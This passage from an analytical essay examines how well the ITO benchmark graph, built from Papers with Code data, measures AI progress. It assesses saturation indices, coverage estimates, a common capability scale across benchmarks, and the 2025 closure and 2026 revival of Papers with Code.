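- "Disbanded" benchmarks have no further results from that year on.

Each icon represents a class, and its size shows how many benchmarks the class contains. The number of active benchmarks in a given year is the number introduced up to the year before, minus the number disbanded so far. This number peaked in 2020.

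That peak is weak evidence of a decline, because the data's cutoff inflates the number of disbanded benchmarks. If a benchmark had results in 2018 and 2020, and its next result came out after the group had downloaded its data, the map would show it as disbanded even though researchers were still using it. Every benchmark has a last recorded result, so the rule, applied literally, counts all of them as disbanded by the final year. The count of active benchmarks therefore has to drop near the end of the data, whatever researchers are doing.

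In *The waves of progress in AI*, Ott (2022) gave a similar warning about an early version of the charts. The number of benchmarks with new best results had stagnated or fallen in 2020 in both vision and language. This might suggest slower progress, but missing recent data could also explain it.

The blog version is also biased in the other direction. Ott kept only benchmarks with at least three results in a single metric, and he removed tasks that had only one benchmark. These filters made the map cleaner, but they took out many benchmarks that researchers had tried once or twice and abandoned, so the map probably shows too little abandonment in the early 2010s, where the cutoff matters less.

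### Whether the bursts were unforeseeable

The abstract also describes gains as "prone to unforeseen bursts", and Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks remains rather unpredictable. They suggest two causes. First, benchmarks measure ability imperfectly, so scores can jump for reasons that have little to do with it. Second, methods move between fields. Researchers took convolutional networks from vision to text classification, and later took transformers from language to vision. Someone following only the vision literature could easily have failed to anticipate the arrival of transformers.

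This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The group described past curves but made no forecasts, and they didn't compare the bursts with forecasts others had made at the time. An irregular curve may still be predictable from other information, such as the computing power used for each model.

A proper test would hide the later results, predict them from the earlier ones and measure the error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) back-tests forecasts on six language benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of its approaches fits an S-shaped curve to the leading models' scores, so the forecast includes a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end.

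*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, which is a good reason to expect that shape. Scores hardly differ while all models are too weak for the benchmark, and they bunch together at the top once all models are strong enough. Smooth growth in ability could therefore produce stagnation, then a burst, then saturation on a single benchmark. The paper puts many benchmarks on one scale and extrapolates the ability of the best models at release. Someone with such a scale in the 2010s might have foreseen at least some of the bursts.

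Extrapolation is also limited because it ignores whatever drives the trend, as the paper acknowledges. All the models that advanced the frontier after the paper's October 2024 cutoff were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Extrapolating from earlier scores could not have predicted this kind of model. So Ott and colleagues may well be right about some of the bursts, but their evidence establishes only that bursts were common.

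### What popular datasets had in common

Researchers concentrated on a few datasets. Among the language datasets that first had results in 2018, the top 22% drew as many papers as all the rest. The group used datasets from a single starting year so that each had about the same time to become popular.

They then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, half from vision and half from language. They expected seven attributes to correlate with popularity, and their results table gives figures for all of them except publication at a top conference or in a top journal.

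| Attribute | Popular | Unpopular | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with results (median) | 14 | 2 | <0.001 |
| Task types (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Dedicated leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |
| Institutions involved (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 |
| Part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |

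The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attribute had no connection with popularity. The first row only confirms that the two groups differ in the way they were chosen to differ. Four of the other attributes have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

That threshold is too lenient here. The tests were one-sided, so they checked for a difference only in the expected direction, which halves the p-value when the difference goes that way. Testing seven attributes also makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction divides the threshold by seven, to about 0.007. With two-sided tests, only the result for the dedicated leaderboard would still pass. That result compares 7 of 20 datasets in one group with none in the other, and an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.008, just above the corrected threshold. The findings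 are reasonable hypotheses, but 40 datasets from the two ends of the ranking are only weak evidence for them.

Cause and effect are also uncertain. Popularity could produce versatility, because the number of task types includes uses that a dataset's makers never planned, and a dataset with 14 papers has had far more chances to pick up a second use than one with two. The group measured popularity by the papers recorded on Papers with Code, and results already collected in a public table are easier to copy into a database, so a leaderboard might increase the number of recorded papers without attracting more researchers.

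### Recommendations

Ott and colleagues recommend designing benchmarks for many tasks and including several sub-benchmarks of different types, so that a specialised model can't quickly exhaust a benchmark. They mention BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of more than 200 tests, as an extreme case. They also suggest "living benchmarks" that people keep updating, though they doubt whether this is practical enough to catch on. Finally, they advise benchmark makers to report several metrics instead of one total score, and to start from the most pressing practical uses rather than from whatever data is easy to get.

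Most of this advice is sensible, but the study supports some of it better than the rest. The popularity analysis modestly supports the advice on versatility and leaderboards. It doesn't show that sub-benchmarks delay saturation, because it compared how many papers used each dataset, not how long its scores kept rising. The advice about practical uses draws on the group's clinical study, where the most wanted tasks had no benchmarks.

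The advice also changed between versions. The preprint called for large teams from many institutions, and its abstract recommended "large-scale community collaboration". The published abstract instead recommends versatility, breadth and real-world utility. This change is consistent with the popularity analysis, which found no clear link between popularity and the number of institutions.

The group recommended that benchmark makers set up their leaderboards directly on Papers with Code, and that journals and conferences encourage authors to submit results there. This recommendation went out of date when the site closed.

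## How far the graph can measure AI progress

### How much is missing

The estimate that Papers with Code held about a third of published SOTA results comes from a small sample. Ott and colleagues picked ten vision datasets and ten language datasets from the site at random and used Google Scholar to find the papers that had introduced or cited them, 7,595 in all. They then read 365 of the citing papers, also picked at random. Of these, 14 (3.8%) reported a score that was the state of the art at the time. If the same rate holds for all 7,595, about 291 of them contain such a result. Papers with Code had SOTA results from 95:

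$$\frac{95}{0.0384 \times 7595} \approx \frac{95}{291} \approx 33\%$$

Fourteen papers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from 2.3% to 6.3%. There could therefore be between 175 and 481 papers with SOTA results, which would put coverage between 20% and 54%. The group chose the sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points, which is larger than the 3.8% they were trying to measure.

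It is also unclear whether the 14 papers are all the papers with SOTA results or only those whose results were missing from Papers with Code. The method description says the annotators looked for missing results, but the calculation treats the 14 as all the papers with SOTA results. If they were only the missing ones, the 291 papers would be in addition to the 95, and coverage would drop to 95 out of 386, or about 25%.

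Both figures are probably too high for AI research as a whole. The 20 datasets came from Papers with Code, so the sample excluded any benchmark not listed there.

Ott and colleagues consider this coverage sufficient for aggregate analyses. They also cite a study by Koch and colleagues, who found that the site over-represented recent work but that the papers it left out mostly had few citations. This is a good defence for some questions. For example, a random third of the results is enough to show whether language benchmarks took off later than vision benchmarks.

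Missing results distort the shape of a single curve more easily. The clustering in the 2022 study used only trajectories with at least five SOTA results spread over at least a year. If the database captures a third of published SOTA results, a benchmark would need about 15 for five to appear, so the filter probably removed some well-used benchmarks along with the neglected ones. Gaps, even random ones, also merge several small steps into one large one, which makes progress look more abrupt than it was.

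The gaps are unlikely to be random, because contributors chose which results to enter and presumably gave more attention to fashionable benchmarks. If they lost interest in a benchmark while researchers kept improving their results on it, the recorded curve would flatten, and nobody could tell this from stagnation using the data alone. If contributors favoured recent papers, the number of active benchmarks would seem to have grown faster than it did. The sample of 365 papers can't show how common such distortions are, because it gives a single coverage figure for all 20 datasets.

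### Why a benchmark gain is not a capability gain

Even complete data would only show how models score on benchmarks. Ott and colleagues describe their analyses as mainly a study of how researchers use benchmarks, rather than of gains in capability, and they call the work of linking scores to real-world impact "very undeveloped".

A model's score can rise with little gain in ability. The test questions may have leaked into its training data, or it may have learned a quirk of the dataset, such as a phrase that reveals the answer. Ott and colleagues mention language systems that scored above the human level on a test, often by exploiting quirks that didn't carry over to other data.

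Faulty tests can also give more knowledgeable models lower scores. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that knew more about these subjects could lose points on those questions. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that more than 60% of the mentions of this benchmark in 2025 model announcements came after FutureHouse published its review.

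Recorded scores can also stay flat while ability grows. Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for a flat curve: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. ITO could help a little in telling these apart, because it includes results that didn't set a record. If papers keep reporting scores just below the record, researchers are evidently still trying. But if a benchmark has no new entries, researchers may have stopped working on it, or contributors may just have stopped entering results.

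### A numerical test for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues supply the quantitative criterion that they found missing from the 2022 study. They call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart by their scores and those scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. Their index compares the best model with the fifth best:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{n}$$

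Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores as fractions, and $n$ is the number of items in the test. The denominator of $R$ estimates how much the gap between the two models could vary by chance. If the gap is small compared with this chance variation, $R$ is close to 0 and $S$ is close to 1. The researchers label values of $S$ of 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

The unusual part is $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective sample size. The ordinary formula for the standard error would use $n$ itself. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. This choice has a big effect, as three invented benchmarks with 10,000 items each show:

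| Best and fifth-best score | Index with the reduced sample size | Index with the full sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 88% | 0.82 | almost 0 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 31% and 30% | 0.98 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the reduced sample size is 100, which gives noise of about 4.4 percentage points. This is larger than the 2-point gap between the best model and the fifth, so the index classes the benchmark as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, however, the noise is only 0.44 points, and the best model is clearly better than the fifth.

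Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their settings matter. When they switched to the full sample size, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring class. The index is therefore fairly good for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks, but much less good for counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

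That affects the main result, that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high class. This is not evidence of a rise from the 35% of trajectories that flattened in the 2022 study, because the samples and methods differ. The 60 are mostly prominent benchmarks for language models, whereas the 2022 study also covered vision and included many obscure datasets. The 2022 clusters are based on how a benchmark's scores compare with its own past scores, while the index is based on how the leading models compare with each other.

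The third row of the table shows a more basic problem. All five top models get more than two thirds of the answers wrong, yet the index is still 0.98. By definition, saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the ceiling is rarely known, so the formula uses the best score so far instead. A benchmark therefore counts as saturated whenever its top scores are close together, however low they are. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a benchmark is stagnating and may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, though stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice. The 2022 measure of relative improvement has the same weakness.

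Some benchmark makers keep their test questions private, hoping the benchmark will last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this works, and they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a strong conclusion. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so four picked at random would all be unsaturated about one time in 15. Even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy protects them.

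They also report that benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. This is partly because of the formula, in which a larger test set size $n$ always gives a lower index for the same two scores. The link between age and saturation doesn't have this problem, but it is modest. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

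In principle, someone could calculate the index from ITO. The graph has the scores, although many of its benchmarks have scores for fewer than five models. Papers with Code results don't include the number of test items, so that would have to come from the original papers.

### Little-used benchmarks, then and now

The 2022 finding that researchers hardly used many of the benchmarks has held up better than the claim of near-saturation. Across all years, the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. In vision, the top 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%. Ott and colleagues concede that missing data exaggerates the number of neglected benchmarks, but they think many really did fail to catch on.

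Baack and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different source, the announcements of 139 models by 11 major AI developers in 2025. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. The most popular benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases they analysed, the tenth in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

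Ott and colleagues counted how often benchmarks were used in research papers over many years, while Baack and colleagues looked at which benchmarks companies chose to advertise in a single year. A benchmark that only one company advertises may still be common in research papers. More than a quarter of the 231 benchmarks also came out in 2025 and had little time to spread. In both studies, though, most benchmarks have too few scores to compare many models.

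In the newer study, Baack and colleagues also argue that developers now establish the state of the art largely in press releases and company blogs rather than in peer-reviewed papers. This shift didn't affect ITO much in 2022. But ITO's records all trace back to papers, so a graph built the same way today would probably miss many of the leading scores, disproportionately those from the companies with the strongest models.

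The kind of sorting that ITO's curators did would be even more useful now. Only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". To compare developers, Baack and colleagues had to create their own 22 categories, based on what each benchmark's makers said it measured. One of the three researchers assigned the benchmarks to categories and the other two reviewed the result, a process much like the one used to build ITO.

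### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

ITO can show that scores on two benchmarks rose in the same year, but it can't show which rise was the bigger advance. Relative improvement can't show this either. Anson Ho and others at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind tackled this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, both on the same scale, and that these determine the score:

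$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ describes how quickly scores rise around that point. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

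The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. These were enough because the benchmarks had models in common. Suppose one model has taken tests X and Y and another has taken Y and Z. Their scores on Y show how far apart the two models are, which helps to place X and Z on the same scale. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Since only differences matter, the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

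On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and the strongest setting of GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them predicted scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5, they would score 1% and 68%. WinoGrande alone would show slow progress near the ceiling, while the invented benchmark alone would show a sudden jump. In ITO these would be two unrelated curves, but on this scale both follow from the same gain of 1.05 units.

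A scale of this kind can measure the speed of progress. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The data also suggest that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This finding needs some caution, because the detection method wrongly found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

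They also checked the scale against a measure other than benchmark percentages. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Capability on the common scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks generally accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data. But time horizons also come from test tasks, so this doesn't establish how much difference a unit of capability makes in ordinary work.

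The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The scale also depends on which benchmarks go into it, and the researchers think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Any errors in the answer keys or differences in test conditions also carry over from the original scores.

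ITO's data could probably have produced such a scale for the 2010s only for some areas of AI. The method needs models that were tested on several of the same benchmarks, and the researchers dropped any model with three or fewer. Many models of that decade did one job, such as translation or image classification, so there would be few links between fields, and inconsistent model names would hide some of those. The formula would also need a different ceiling for BLEU scores. On the other hand, the common scale uses 38 benchmarks, about a hundredth of the number in the 2022 study. It is much better for measuring how fast the leading general-purpose models improve, while ITO is better for finding out which tasks researchers tested at all.

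### The closure of Papers with Code and its revival

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut the site down without notice on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). Codesota presents itself as a successor to the site, so it isn't a neutral source. It reports that the old address now leads to Trending Papers, a Hugging Face page. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025) announced the page on 28 July and describes it as a ranking of papers by recent activity on GitHub, where users give stars to software they like. The page is useful for finding popular work, but it doesn't replace the leaderboards.

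ITO's updates had already stopped when the site closed, since the Vienna group had last imported data three years earlier. The updates can't resume in the old way, because the site will export no more data.

Copies of the site's last export survive on GitHub and Hugging Face. Coursera, the online course provider, says the GitHub repository is still public and contains the papers, methods, datasets and evaluation tables as JSON files, but nothing added to the field since July 2025. The Hugging Face copy, *paperswithcode Archive*, has about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, and 15,000 dataset entries. Its evaluation tables have only about 2,250 rows, but each row probably holds a whole task with many nested results.

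Someone could still extend ITO from July 2022 to July 2025, though a curator would have to sort the new tasks and metrics. The extension would be worthwhile for many areas of research because it would show which curves that were flat in 2022 later rose sharply. It would be less useful for the most capable language models if their developers had by then started reporting results in announcements instead of papers.

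Niels Rogge launched his revival of Papers with Code in May 2026. A week later, he reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) that the site had about 3,000 evaluations, roughly a ninth of the number of results in version 1.01 of ITO. Its search engine covers over 110,000 papers, according to Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search on Papers*.

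The new site fixes some of the old problems. A leaderboard can now show several metrics, and the one for object detection lists speed as well as precision. Users can submit blog posts and code repositories as well as papers, which should help capture results that companies publish outside journals and conferences. AI software tags each submission with its task and methods, which is part of the work that ITO's curators did by hand.

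Its coverage is still narrow, and the gaps are again systematic. Rogge began with the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running downloadable models. The early leaderboards therefore probably have the fewest results for closed commercial models, which hold many of the current records.
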